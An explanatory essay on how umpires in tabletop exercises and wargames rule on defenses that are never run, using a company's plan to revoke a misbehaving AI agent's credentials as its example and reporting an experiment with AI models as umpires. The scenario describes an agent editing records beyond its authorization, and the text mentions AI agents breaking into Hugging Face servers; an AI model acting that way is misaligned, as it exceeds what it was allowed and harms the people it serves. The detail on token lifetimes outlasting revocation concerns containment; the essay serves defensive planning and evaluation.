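# Judging Defenses That Exercises Cannot Run: Umpires, Errors and AI Incident Plans

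## What it means to judge a defense that is not run

An exercise is a planned rehearsal or contest in which people or AI systems respond to an invented situation. Armed forces, emergency services, companies and AI developers hold exercises to practise for bad events and to test their plans. Participants propose many actions that nobody carries out, such as firing a missile or shutting down a data center, so an umpire (wargamers also say adjudicator) has to decide what each would have done. Each decision on one action or defense is a ruling.

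Suppose a company runs an AI agent, a program built on a language model that carries out tasks through other software with little supervision. The company holds a tabletop exercise, in which participants say what they would do but don't operate any real systems. The facilitator announces that the agent has begun editing customer records that nobody told it to touch. The head of security says the team would revoke the agent's credentials within ten minutes. Nobody actually revokes them, so someone has to judge whether the edits would stop at minute ten.

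The right answer depends on how the agent proves its identity. Suppose the company manages identities with Microsoft's Entra ID. When a program signs in, it receives an access token, a digital pass that it presents with each request. The token lasts one hour by default. Disabling the agent's account stops it from getting new tokens, but applications that rely on access tokens will normally accept the old one until it expires. If the agent renewed its token five minutes before the order to revoke its access, it can keep editing for another 55 minutes, even if staff disable the account immediately.

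Continuous access evaluation is a quicker route, in which Entra ID signals the application to stop accepting a token before it expires. It is meant to work in near real time, but Microsoft warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. Agents also often run under a service principal, an identity that belongs to an application instead of a person. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) says that administrators can cut off a service principal quickly too, if its tokens carry the right marker. So the ten-minute claim could be correct, wrong by five minutes, or wrong by most of an hour, and the staff behave the same way in each case.

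A facilitator may know none of this. Synergetic Solutions' *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026), a tabletop script from a consultancy, has a similar plot, in which a support agent at a 35-person software firm edits other customers' records using a credential that the firm's 90-day rotation policy should have retired. Under the script's ground rules, the facts are as the facilitator reads them. This keeps the discussion moving, but it also means that nothing in the exercise can expose a mistake about revocation.

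US agencies now ask AI developers to prepare for this sort of event. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), joint guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, covers incidents in which highly capable agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take. The agencies advise developers to build ways to block or terminate an agent rapidly, to test those controls before deploying them, and to run drills and simulations. A company that runs the drill without testing the controls has only an umpire's ruling on whether they would work.

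### Kinds of exercise

Exercises differ in how much really happens and how much somebody has to judge. The tabletop is at the discussion end of this range. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) describes a facilitator who presents a scenario and asks questions, while participants discuss their roles and deploy no equipment. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US emergency management agency FEMA, separates a basic tabletop, whose scenario stays constant, from an advanced one, in which scripted messages change the situation and the players' decisions affect what follows. The advanced form needs more rulings because each decision has to have a consequence.

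A wargame adds an opponent. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) defines it as a model or simulation of warfare without actual forces, in which players on opposing sides make decisions that shape events and respond to them. *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* (Turnitsa, 2016) divides manual wargames into the seminar game, where experts talk through each move and its result, and the tabletop wargame, which has a map, pieces and rules for combat. The similar names can be confusing, because a tabletop wargame is a board game with fairly formal rules, while a tabletop exercise is a conversation.

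In a cyber exercise on a network, defenders type real commands into a practice system. This is one type of what Grance and colleagues call functional exercises, where staff perform their duties in a simulated operational environment. The commands either work or fail on the practice network, so nobody has to rule on them, but someone still has to judge whether the real network would behave the same way.

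A red-team event sends mock attackers against a defense. NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach* describes a version in which the attackers aim to show both the impact of successful attacks and what works for the defenders in an operational environment. Someone actually carries out the attack, but the defenders' later steps, such as calling the police or shutting down a service, may only be discussed. Results are also specific to the organization tested. For example, Geller (2026), in *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results*, reported that two CISA red-team engagements came out very differently.

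A live test runs the defense itself against a real or simulated attack and measures what the defense does. Grance and colleagues give the example of activating a call tree, the chain of phone calls staff use to alert each other, and checking whether it finishes within its time limit. In a live test of the ten-minute claim, an agent would make harmless requests while testers revoked its credentials and logged the last request that got through.

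Few events are purely one kind. Grance and colleagues note that even in a test of a full recovery plan, the staff may tell participants that a backup tape has failed or that a road is closed. These declared effects, which staff often hand over as "white cards", are rulings within an otherwise live event.

### Blue, Red, White and the umpire

In military and cyber exercises, Blue is the defending side, Red is the attacking side, and White is the staff who run the exercise and rule on it. In the wargames that Weuve and colleagues discuss, Blue always consists of players, while Red may be a team of players or a role that the White staff take on. When the White staff play Red, the people who choose the attack also decide whether it succeeds.

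Cyber exercises give White even more duties. The *White Team* entry in NIST's security glossary assigns that group the refereeing, the scoring and the assessment afterwards, and makes it responsible for ensuring that the event causes no operational problems for the defender. NIST's *blue team* entry calls White a neutral group. Even if White favors neither Red nor Blue, a referee who must also keep the business running has good reason to stop a defense from being carried out and to rule on it instead.

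An umpire can be one person, a panel, a rulebook or an AI system, and may work from fixed rules, judgment or both. The job is the same in each case. Turnitsa describes it as examining the resources each side commits and the actions it proposes, comparing them with the opponent's in light of time, space and circumstances, and generating a result. In the case of the misbehaving agent, the defender's resources include an administrator who is awake and has the right permissions, and the agent's include a token of a certain age. The result should be just as concrete, for instance that the last edit goes through at minute 40. A single ruling like this cannot show that the whole plan works. Turnitsa observes that adjudication typically produces tangible effects and leaves players or a referee to interpret whether the plan is succeeding.

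### Why organizations do not run the defense

The most obvious reason not to run a defense in an exercise is that it could disrupt operations. A slide deck by Saul (2026), who manages the incident response team at Amazon's cloud business, tells customers to work out in advance what they can isolate without breaking production. Revoking a credential that forty other services share would stop all forty. Grance and colleagues say that because tests can disrupt operations, organizations sometimes test on systems that mimic the real ones, especially when they lack strong confidence that the test will succeed. This is prudent, but it means that the defenses people doubt most are the least likely to be tried on the real system. Exercises therefore rely more on rulings and imitations for the defenses where accurate results matter most.

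Other defenses cannot be run because they do not exist yet. Turnitsa's wargames for discovery explore proposed future situations and new courses of action, which may rely on forces that have only been planned. Still other defenses have to stay secret. A military unit that demonstrates a classified capability, or a company that shows its detection rules to outsiders, may make the defense less effective by revealing it.

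Running a defense also takes resources. FEMA describes full-scale exercises, which mobilize people and equipment as if the incident were real, as typically the most complex and resource-intensive kind. Unlike a tabletop exercise, which needs only a room, they need a large site, close attention to safety and the cooperation of several agencies.

The last obstacle is that a plan may rely on parties who are absent from the exercise, such as a cloud provider's support desk, a regulator or the police. In functional exercises, staff whom Grance and colleagues call simulators play them. A simulator who answers the phone on the first ring has ruled that the provider answers promptly, although nobody in the room may notice the ruling.

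### How a misjudgment comes to light

A misjudgment is a ruling that differs from what the defense would have done under the scenario's conditions. Nobody can observe what the defense would have done, because it did not run. Misjudgments can be found by comparing the ruling with one of three things: a later real event, a later live test, or a repeat ruling on the same case.

A real event involves a real adversary or malfunction, tired staff and all the dependencies that a scenario writer forgot, but it rarely matches the scenario. The agent may hold a different kind of credential, or the company may have fixed the weakness since the exercise. A single event is also weak evidence about a ruling that gave odds. The Australian Defence Force's *Adjudication*, background reading for a wargaming course, gives the example of a one-in-six chance of destroying a target, which the umpire settles by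 rolling a die. If the real shot hits, the one-in-six estimate may still have been right, and checking it would take many comparable cases.

In a live test, the organization chooses the conditions and can repeat them. Revoking access on ten different days would show how long access lasts after revocation and how much that varies. But tests are less demanding than incidents. Grance and colleagues advise organizers to notify participants well in advance and avoid peak periods, which protects the business but removes some of the strain that might break the defense. If the defense fails even under these easier conditions, that is strong evidence against a generous ruling, at least where the test setup resembles the real one. A pass mostly shows that the mechanism works when people are ready for it.

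The easiest check is a repeat ruling, in which the organizer gives the same written case to a second umpire, or to the first umpire some weeks later, and compares the answers. If one umpire rules that the agent is out by minute ten and another rules that it is not, one of them is wrong, but the comparison cannot show which. Both may also be wrong when they agree. Rewinding a game to a contested ruling does not solve this. The Australian Defence Force's course notes list the obstacles: players cannot forget what happened the first time, someone whose aggression got them into trouble may turn cautious, and there is often no time left. Where dice settle outcomes, the organizer should compare the odds that the umpires set, because the rolls can differ even when the umpires agree.

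### Bias and noise

Bias is error in the same direction across many rulings, while noise is variation between rulings on the same case. Repeating a ruling can expose noise, but finding bias requires comparing rulings with an outside measurement from an event or a test.

For a set of rulings on one case, the two combine in a simple identity:

mean squared error = bias² + noise variance

Here bias is the average ruling minus the true value, and noise variance is the average squared distance of the rulings from their average. The identity is exact because deviations from an average sum to zero, so the cross term drops out.

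Suppose four umpires, working separately, estimate how many minutes the agent keeps its access after the order to revoke. Their rulings are 10, 20, 20 and 30. A live test then gives 40. The errors are −30, −20, −20 and −10, and their squares average 450. The average ruling is 20, so the bias is −20 and its square is 400. The rulings lie 10, 0, 0 and 10 minutes from their average, so the noise variance is 50. The squared bias and the noise variance add up to the average squared error of 450.

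A second panel answers 10, 30, 50 and 70. Its average is 40, the correct answer, so its bias is zero and its mean squared error equals its noise variance, 500. By this measure, a single umpire drawn from this panel does slightly worse than one drawn from the first. But averaging the second panel's answers removes all the error, while averaging the first panel's leaves the company 20 minutes too optimistic. Before the live test, most people would have trusted the first panel more because its members nearly agreed.

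The arithmetic also works for yes-or-no rulings, with "the defense holds" counted as 1 and "it fails" as 0. If the defense in fact fails and seven out of ten umpires say it holds, the bias is 0.7 and its square is 0.49. The noise variance is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. The squared bias and the noise variance add up to 0.70, the share of umpires who were wrong.

A gap in one case may be peculiar to that case, so it takes a series of cases to show that umpires are biased for or against the defense. An umpire errs for the defense by counting a revocation as successful when it would have come too late, and against the defense by letting the agent continue when the quick route would have cut it off in seconds. An umpire who makes both errors equally often has no overall bias but may still be wrong half the time, so a fair audit counts the two kinds of error separately.

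Umpires' errors for and against a defense are unlikely to surface equally often. When an umpire wrongly rules for the defense, a weak control stays in place, where the next incident can expose it. When an umpire wrongly rules against it, the company may replace a control that worked, and after that nobody has a reason to test the old one. For that reason alone, known misjudgments will probably make umpires look more favorable to the defense than they are.

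### Training people and measuring plans

How much a wrong ruling matters depends on what the exercise is for. Weuve and colleagues sort the stated objectives of wargames into education and research, and research includes testing strategies and plans. They call a game healthy if it meets its objectives, so the same ruling can be harmless in one game and ruin another.

Suppose the company wants its managers to practise telling customers about a breach, and the facilitator grants the ten-minute revocation so that the group can get to the customer calls. The managers still get their practice, and the ruling does little harm beyond giving them a false impression of the controls. A harsh ruling could give them even better practice, since a failed revocation would force them to improvise. But if the company wants to know whether its plan would contain the agent, a facilitator who grants the revocation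 has assumed the answer that the exercise was meant to find.

The standard for a good ruling depends on its purpose. The Australian Defence Force's notes give adjudication two purposes. One is to give players an outcome, which must be plausible and timely. The other is to support analysis, which also requires the players' reasoning, and records that let analysts trace odd results to their source. Plausibility is a weak standard for measurement. For example, revoking access in ten minutes sounds plausible to nearly everyone who hasn't checked how long a token stays valid. Weuve and colleagues, following Perla, regard the models inside a wargame as "devices to move play along rather than measures to evaluate player success".

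One event often serves both purposes. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* aimed to explore how government and industry could share information about AI incidents, and its second exercise also tested a draft playbook for doing so. A discussion can show whether the right people know whom to call, but not how long a revocation takes. Compliance rules may blur the difference further. Grance and colleagues cite a federal requirement, in force when they wrote in 2006, that agencies conduct "exercises or tests" of their incident response capabilities at least once a year. Under that wording, a discussion satisfied the requirement as fully as a test that shut down a system.

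## How umpires turn a claimed defense into a result

Suppose the head of security at the company with the misbehaving agent estimates that revoking the agent's credentials has an 80% chance of ending the edits within ten minutes. The umpire has to use that estimate to decide whether the edits stop, then tell the players the result so they can react. Military umpires have done the same job for two centuries. Their methods differ mainly in where the odds come from and how far the umpire may change them.

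### Tables, dice and the turn to judgment

The Prussian army adopted a wargame, or Kriegsspiel, by Georg Leopold von Reiswitz in 1812. As Schuurman (2019), in *A Game of Contexts*, describes it, the two teams sat in separate rooms and handed written orders to an umpire, who could forbid unrealistic moves. In 1824 Reiswitz's son added dice, along with tables that converted each throw into losses according to the troops, the range and the terrain. (Turnitsa describes the original tables differently, as fixed expected losses with no dice.)

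By the 1870s many officers had lost patience with the tables. In 1873 Jacob Meckel, a Prussian lieutenant, complained that calculating losses slowed the game and still gave unrealistic results. In his example, three platoons charge across open ground at two platoons in good cover. The attackers lose a third of their men on the way and arrive with the same numbers as the defenders, so the rules give them a good chance of winning. Meckel thought their morale would break long before they got there. He wanted the umpire to stop after each round of fighting, consider the state of the troops, and choose which column of odds to read the die against. Schuurman thinks this probably made the game more realistic and almost certainly made it slower.

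Julius von Verdy du Vernois went further in 1876 and dropped the dice, tables and detailed rules. His umpire decided each fight as he saw fit, but was supposed to give his reasons in the discussion afterwards. The change appealed partly because it made games faster, but also because many players had begun to exploit the rules to win instead of studying military problems, according to a Naval Postgraduate School history, *Distant History (including First Generation war games)*.

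### Rigid adjudication

In rigid adjudication, fixed rules determine the result and the umpire only applies them. The U.S. Naval War College's *War Gamers' Handbook* (2013) compares this to chess. The umpire receives an order and the facts the rules require. In Turnitsa's example, a naval gun fires 100 rounds, each with a one-in-four chance of hitting, so the umpire records 25 hits. Under other rules, the umpire uses the same kind of odds but rolls a die to decide each case.

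Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, sets out a complete rule of the second kind, from an exercise in which AI systems can act as umpires. A player states the odds of success and lists reasons for and against. The umpire subtracts the stated percentage from 100, divides by five and adds one, which gives the target for a 20-sided die. A claim of 80% gives a target of 5, and 16 of the 20 faces reach it. The umpire then adds one to the roll for each reason in favor and subtracts one for each reason against, up to a net three either way. (The full rule also adjusts for resources, and a roll of 1 always fails.)

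Suppose the head of security gives two reasons the defense would work: an administrator is on call, and the agent has only one account. The one reason against is that the agent's access token may remain valid after the account is gone. The net bonus is one, so a roll of 4 is now enough and the chance of success rises to 85%.

The rule is consistent, but its main input comes from the person whose defense is being judged. It probably also counts the same reasons twice, since the head of security presumably said 80% because of the administrator and the single account. With three reasons in favor and none against, the claim would become 95%. In Epstein's exercise, the players' stated odds averaged 58.5%, and the rulebook raised that to 74.3%. Epstein notes that the Naval War College's rigid tables avoid this problem because they use data that do not depend on the player's claims.

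Data can go out of date, though. Robert Rubel of the Naval War College describes a case in an essay that Weuve and colleagues printed as an appendix. The staff of a large student game were using a computer simulation, the Rand Strategic Assessment System, to judge moves, and Blue's air commanders kept complaining about the outcomes. The staff eventually found that the program gave Blue's tactical aircraft only 25% effectiveness at night. Apparently someone had written that code before infrared imaging and night vision goggles came into use, and it had stayed unchanged through years of updates to the rest of the program.

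This was bias without noise, so repeat runs could not have exposed it. The players found it because it hurt them. If the code had been too generous, Blue's commanders would have had much less reason to complain. In the same way, a rule that revocation takes effect at once could go unchallenged in a cyber rulebook for years.

### Semi-rigid adjudication

In the Naval War College's Halsey games, the rules produce a result and the umpire may change it. *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) summarizes talks from a forum at the college, including one by Craig Koerner on these games, in which student officers replay the same few scenarios. Umpires assess every shot, singly or in groups, mostly from spreadsheets that all teams can see. The numbers come from real operations, exercises, weapons tests, intelligence assessments and earlier Halsey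 games. Reusing numbers from earlier games is risky because an umpire's guess in one game could be mistaken for data in a later one.

Epstein's version lets the umpire adjust the bonus within limits but requires a written reason and a statement of confidence. In the revocation case, an umpire who knows that tokens last an hour by default might decide that the one reason against outweighs the two in favor and change the bonus from plus one to minus three. The roll now has to be at least 8, which gives a 65% chance of success.

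If the umpire may change only the bonus, the revocation must get at least a 65% chance of success, even when the umpire is certain it will fail. The limit therefore restrains well-informed umpires as well as careless ones. Some games set no such limit. At the Naval War College, for example, the lead umpire can overrule the result.

The method is also slow. Turnitsa points out that it keeps the delays of expert judgment and adds the work of feeding data into a system. In the US Army's future-concepts games, which combine a dense rulebook with expert umpires, one turn takes around six hours.

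### Free adjudication

In free adjudication, the umpire decides the result by judgment. The Naval War College compares this to judging an art show, and often uses the method because large-scale military questions rarely fit a table. Turnitsa adds that free adjudication can handle situations that no rule-writer foresaw, but it takes a lot of staff time and leaves room for opinion and bias.

The umpire treats the 80% chance that the revocation works as one more claim to judge. An umpire who expects the token to stay valid for most of an hour might put the chance at 30%, while one who once watched an administrator cut off an account in seconds might say 90%. Verdy's umpire would announce the outcome directly. In Epstein's version, the umpire sets the target for a die roll, and the roll decides the outcome.

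Pete Pellegrino, who leads adjudication in the college's wargaming department, told the forum that expert judgment is still rule-based, but the rules are in the expert's head and come from personal experience. That experience varies greatly between experts and may not cover the case being judged. Pellegrino doubted that anyone could say how to repel 20 bombers at sea, since no one has done it often enough to know.

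The volume of orders makes this worse. The college's large games typically have two moves a day, with two hours to judge each. In one of them, Global 14B, the players submitted an average of 683 orders per move. If that game kept to the usual two hours, the umpires had to deal with an order every ten and a half seconds. Sorting and sequencing can take up to a third of the time, which would cut that to seven seconds. A team of experts shares the load, so each order gets more attention than that, but the umpires still don't have time to check details such as how long a token lasts.

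The umpires in Global 14B turned the 683 orders into 214 items of feedback. Merging orders makes a readable story, but it may leave no separate ruling on a given defense to check later.

More time helps umpires but limits how many moves a game can include. The Navy Warfare Development Command runs games by email and gives its umpires two weeks per move. A lead umpire reviews the decisions, and the staff can show players the assumptions and source documents behind them. The games normally last only two to four moves, and recent ones stopped at two.

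### Matrix games and estimative probability

In a matrix game, as Turnitsa describes it, a player explains why an action should succeed, opponents explain why it shouldn't, the referee sets a probability and a die roll determines the result. In the revocation case, Red would argue that the agent's token outlasts its account. The head of security might reply that the company's applications can reject a token before it expires. A referee who can't tell who is right could set the probability at 50%.

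Argument brings out facts that a lone umpire would miss, if someone in the room knows them. Jeremy Sepinsky of CNA, a US research organization, told the forum that debate between experts suits topics where nobody knows what numbers to put in a model. He also argued that better models add little accuracy, because the largest error in a wargame comes from people's inability to predict their own future decisions. His reasoning is good for games about what leaders would do, but weaker for a revocation, because everything after the administrator's command depends on software.

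*Beyond the Matrix* (2023), from Britain's defense research laboratory, Dstl, lists problems the laboratory has seen in matrix games as people usually run them. Umpires improvise their rulings, so similar actions can get different rulings even within one game. Confident speakers do well, and the most senior or expert person can crowd out everyone else. Poor records make it hard to see why things happened. Dstl's answer was Contested, a matrix game with rigid adjudication. Players choose from a long list of actions, and a booklet gives each action's chance of success and possible effects. The designers reviewed and tested the booklet in advance, and players can inspect and change it. However, any bias in the booklet affects every game that uses it.

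In estimative probability, the group sets the odds instead of the referee. Epstein describes the procedure used by Tom Mouat, who commands a British military wargaming school. Each participant privately chooses a card with odds between 10% and 90%, and everyone reveals their cards at once. In groups of fewer than about twenty, the median becomes the ruling, so one extreme answer has little effect. The organizer also records the spread of answers.

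Suppose five people rule on the revocation and their cards show 10%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 80%, for a median of 60%. The 10% came from the engineer who runs the identity system and knows that the token has 55 minutes left. Taking the median limits a crank's influence, but here it discards the only informed answer. Someone who looked at the spread might ask the engineer to explain, although in Epstein's test with a panel of AI umpires, the spread didn't indicate which rulings were fragile. Dstl warns that the cards can reinforce groupthink. Revealing them simultaneously stops people from copying each other's numbers but doesn't correct a mistake they all share.

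### The same roll under each method

The odds above are invented, apart from the formula that produces the rigid result. Now suppose the die comes up 9 each time.

| Method | Source of the odds | Chance of success | Lowest passing roll | Result on a 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | The player's claim, put through a formula | 85% | 4 | Edits stop |
| Semi-rigid | The formula, adjusted by the umpire | 65% | 8 | Edits stop |
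| Free | The umpire who expects the token to last | 30% | 15 | Edits continue |
| Matrix game | The referee, after hearing both sides | 50% | 11 | Edits continue |
| Estimative probability | The median of five estimates | 60% | 9 | Edits stop |

Epstein reports a real pair of rulings like this. A player claimed a 60% chance and the die showed 10. The published rules set a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. When Epstein gave the same action and roll to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as a free umpire, it set a target of 12 and added nothing, and the action failed.

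A die is only partly suited to settling the revocation. *Dice, Risk & Adjudication* (Mouat, 2025) gives the example of a marksman whose record shows more than 80% of shots on target. Wind, nerves and movement differ from one shot to the next, so a die can fairly represent them. Some of the 80% for the revocation may also reflect real variation, such as how recently the agent renewed its token. But much of it reflects the head of security's ignorance of how the company has set up its systems. Rolling a die for that part leaves to luck something an engineer could look up.

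### What the players hear

Umpires can use any of these methods with or without the players present. In closed adjudication, they decide without the players and send back a report. At the Naval War College, each team learns only what its command would plausibly know. Under that rule, the head of security might hear that customers are still complaining, but not that the token is still valid. Players often conclude that the umpires don't know what they are doing, and some stop taking the game seriously. Pellegrino calls the resulting quarrel between experts "SME-on-SME violence", where SME is military shorthand for subject matter expert.

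Rubel describes umpires who report a percentage of losses and never explain it, because they have no time or can't say what their professional judgment rested on. The players then have to guess why their forces did badly. Some missing information is realistic, since real commanders don't see everything, but here the game created the shortage, and it affects the players' next decisions. A security team that hears only "revocation failed" can't tell whether to look for a second credential or wait for the first to expire.

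The Naval War College defines open adjudication as a guided discussion in which both sides are present and the players settle the result. This lets an engineer correct a mistake about tokens on the spot, but everyone has to sit through every ruling, and Red hears how Blue's defense works. In a company exercise with no Red team, nobody has the job of arguing that the defense would fail.

### The hand wave

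Umpires under time pressure often allow actions without checking that they are feasible. Rubel calls this the hand wave and traces it to umpires who judge the game too abstractly. They may allow something that breaks the laws of physics, skip the detailed logistics, or credit a unit with more than it can do. Rubel's example is a Marine brigade that joins up with its stored equipment at sea, which nobody had shown to be possible. Weuve and colleagues point out that an umpire can also use a hand wave to block a realistic action.

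"The team revokes the credentials, so the agent is out" is a hand wave in this sense because it describes several steps as one. Someone has to identify the right account, an administrator with the right permissions has to act, and every application has to stop accepting the token.

Rubel accepts some unproven assumptions, because a game about equipment that does not exist yet has to assume that the equipment works. Such assumptions do harm when nobody keeps track of them and a senior reader takes the report's conclusions as findings. He wants the game director to insist that umpires log the major assumptions behind their rulings, so that analysts can trace a result back to them and decide whether it supports a conclusion. For the revocation, a useful entry would be, "We assumed that applications reject the token at once, but did not check. If they don't, edits continue for up to an hour."

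Umpires in a game like Global 14B hardly have time to keep the log, and it captures only the assumptions they notice. An umpire who has never heard of access tokens will write that the team disabled the account, but not that the ruling assumes this also revoked its tokens. The log therefore works best when someone who runs the real system reads it afterwards.

### Why gunfire is easier to judge than a cyberattack

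Several speakers at the 2022 forum found gunfire and missiles relatively easy to rule on but detection, which the military classes as intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, much harder. Koerner said nobody really knows what happens when a headquarters has too much going on and a vulnerable enemy unit slips past unseen. Sepinsky had the same difficulty with the effects of knocking out a group of satellites.

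Umpires have little to look up when they judge cyber or information operations. Odds for weapons can come from trials, individual records and past battles. Mouat classes cyber as "unmeasurable", along with politics, morale and influence, because human nature or a lack of data matters more there. The forum's organizers also say that a lack of rules and tables makes it hard to judge how information operations, such as propaganda, affect public opinion. Halsey games run at the Secret level, so their umpires may lack better information that is classified above it. By 2022 the Army had added a cyber module to its rules but was still working through the module's shortcomings.

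The effects of detection are also harder to trace than those of a shell, because observers can usually count the damage a shell does. A detection's effect depends on what somebody does next, and an alert has no effect if the analyst on duty closes it. Missed intrusions may leave no record, so a table built from known cases would make detection look too reliable.

Wargamers have tried to build such tables anyway. For a game about hiding and finding forces, the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory created a score for how well Red understood Blue's position. Red had to name what it was attacking and where it was aiming, and the umpires used the score to judge each target separately. With this method, umpires at least have to decide what the attacker knows before they decide whether the attack works.

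Stephen Downes-Martin, also of the Naval War College, warned in *Adjudication* (2013) that the common methods become unreliable on new problems with little experience or data behind them, and gave information warfare as an example. An incident with an AI agent combines familiar and unfamiliar parts. Staff can measure the time between a revocation order and the last accepted request as often as they like, much as they can with gunfire. They would find it much harder to tabulate whether a tired analyst would notice the strange edits. A ruling that the team "contains the agent in ten minutes" covers both the delay and the analyst's chance of noticing.

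## How much the result depends on the umpire

On a roll of 9, three of the five methods stopped the agent's edits and two let them continue, but most of the odds used were made up for illustration. To measure how much the umpire matters, someone has to take a set of existing rulings, change only the umpire, and count how many results change. Epstein did this in October 2026, using AI systems as the umpires.

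### The same action and the same roll

The actions Epstein used came from an exercise about a real incident in July 2026, when AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The exercise covers the aftermath and what investigators could prove. It has seven roles, including the lab, the investigators, a regulator and the next generation of AI agents, and each role follows a fixed script for six turns. Epstein used nine games, one for each combination of three standards of evidence and three sequences of dice rolls. Each game had 42 actions, so there were 378 rulings to repeat.

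For each action, a judge AI (an AI system used as umpire) read the scenario, the standard of evidence, the player's stated odds, the arguments on each side, the player's resources and its own earlier rulings in that game. It then ruled using the original die roll. Because the roll stayed the same, only the umpire could turn a success into a failure. For example, one action in the previous section passed on a roll of 10 under the published rules but failed under Gemini 3.1 Pro.

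Epstein did not let the games continue from the new results. If a changed ruling on turn two had led players to act differently on turn five, nobody could have told which later differences came from the umpire. The experiment therefore measures how often rulings change, but not how much those changes might affect the way a whole game ends.

An AI system can answer the same question differently when asked again. To measure this, Epstein had Anthropic's Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each rule on all the actions again. The table gives the share of outcomes that changed.

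| Comparison | Semi-rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 against its own re-run | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro against its own re-run | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Opus 5 against Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.7% | 17.5% |

A re-run changed about 3% to 6% of outcomes when the judges started from the rulebook's numbers (semi-rigid judging), and 14% to 16% when they set the odds themselves (free judging). The gap was 13 percentage points for Opus and 7 for Gemini. The semi-rigid judge did not change more outcomes than the free judge in any of the nine games.

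The last row includes the noise of both judges. Even two judges with no real difference between them would disagree about as often as the average of their re-run rates, which is 4.4% under semi-rigid and 14.7% under free adjudication. Swapping one judge for the other added only about 3 percentage points under either method, and nine games are too few to be sure of even that increase. How much freedom the judge had therefore affected consistency more than which company built it.

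Some of this is unsurprising, since a judge that starts from a fixed number has less room to vary. But under the semi-rigid method Gemini kept the rulebook's target on 93% of rulings and Opus on only 16%, yet Opus changed fewer outcomes when it ruled again, so the judges did not become stable just by copying the rulebook. The re-runs came six weeks after the first runs, and Epstein had not fixed the two systems' exact versions, so some of the variation between runs may come from updates.

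None of these percentages is an error rate, because the exercise has no correct answers to check the rulings against. Epstein plans to have two human wargamers rule on 40 of the actions without seeing the AI rulings, but had not done so when the paper came out, so there are no human rulings to compare with the AI ones yet.

The evidence is also limited, because all 378 rulings come from one scenario and the same scripted actions recur from game to game. Epstein also built the system being tested. The exercise belongs to The Long Game Project, a consultancy that Epstein founded and that could profit from wider use of these methods.

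### Why the pass rate hides the changes

Under the published rules, 271 of the 378 actions succeeded. Epstein also tried a panel of four judge AIs (Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.6), each ruling separately as a free umpire, and took the median of their odds as the ruling. Under the panel, 279 actions succeeded, only eight more than under the rules.

The pass rate was 72% under the rules and 74% under the panel, but the panel changed 40 outcomes. It turned 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. Most of these changes canceled out in the total, so an auditor who compared only the pass rates would have found nothing wrong. The other AI umpires showed the same pattern to varying degrees. Gemini as a free umpire changed 44 outcomes and lowered the total number of successes by 20.

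The panel had almost no bias relative to the rulebook but disagreed with it on about one action in nine. That may not matter in a training exercise. But a company that wants to know whether revocation would stop its agent needs the ruling on revocation to be right. An umpire can get that ruling wrong and still be about right on average, because an opposite error on a press release can cancel it out.

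The panel's internal disagreement did not reveal the shaky rulings, although Epstein had expected it to. The panel departed from the rulebook on 9.1% of actions when the judges' odds all lay within 15 percentage points of each other, and on 10.5% when they were more than 35 points apart. The correlation between the spread of the odds and a changed outcome was 0.02, effectively zero.

This is a weaker test of the spread than it appears. Epstein never re-ran the panel, so a "changed" outcome here is one that differs from the rulebook's. If four umpires agree closely that the rulebook is wrong, the spread is narrow but the outcome still counts as changed. A wide spread might still predict which rulings would change if the same panel ruled again.

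The panel's judges could also answer that they were not sure, but none did in 1,511 rulings. Epstein counted a judge as unsure if it gave its confidence as below 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The lowest confidence any judge gave was 0.56, and the average was 0.76. When a human umpire admits to not knowing how long the company's tokens last, the organizer knows to look it up, but these judges gave no such warning.

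Anyone who compares umpires should look at their final odds, because the target or bonus alone can mislead. On one action, the four judges set die-roll targets of 14, 11, 17 and 12 and added bonuses of 3, 3, 9 and 6, so the chances of success were 50%, 65%, 65% and 75%. The second and third judges gave the same odds even though their targets were six points apart. Epstein at first took the median target and the median bonus separately, which gave a different ruling from the median of the odds on 307 of the 378 actions.

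### Generosity built into the rules

The published rules raised the players' average odds from 58.5% to 74.3% without any umpire's judgment.

The increase comes from the bonus that the rules add to the roll, because the target for the die only reproduces the player's claim. Each point of bonus is worth five percentage points, so the average bonus must have been slightly more than three. The reasons for and against can add at most three, so the adjustment for resources must also have contributed.

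The list of reasons probably had a large effect on the result, because the player supplies it and can usually think of more reasons why the action would work than why it wouldn't. A rule that awards points for each reason therefore favors whoever proposes the action, whether Blue is proposing a defense or Red an attack.

The judge AIs did not remove this generosity. Their average odds ranged from 67% to 77% depending on the judge and the method, all well above what the players had claimed. The panel's targets had almost no relation to the players' stated odds (a correlation of 0.09), yet it still gave actions an average chance of 75%. The close agreement between the panel and the rulebook here is poor evidence that 75% is right, because every judge read the same case for the action, written from the player's side.

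It is also possible that the stated odds were too low and the rules corrected them, but nobody can tell without correct answers. An organizer can still find out how much a rulebook adds to the odds before the exercise starts, by running some typical claims through it and comparing the odds before and after.

### How many rulings a finding rests on

The exercise had four published findings, and Epstein traced each to the rulings that produced it. The table shows how many of the nine games supported each finding, first under the published rules and then under six combinations of judge AI and method. The last column shows how often that number changed when a judge ruled a second time.

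| Finding | Rulings behind it | Published rules | Six AI umpires | Re-runs that changed the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A condition on releasing future agents is adopted | 190 | 9 games | 9 | 1 of 4 |
| The lab gives outside investigators access | 76 | 3 games | 2 to 3 | 2 of 4 |
| New agents take up their predecessors' work | 15 | 6 games | 6 to 9 | 4 of 4 |
| Investigators name a weakness in their evidence | 11 | 8 games | 7 to 8 | 1 of 4 |

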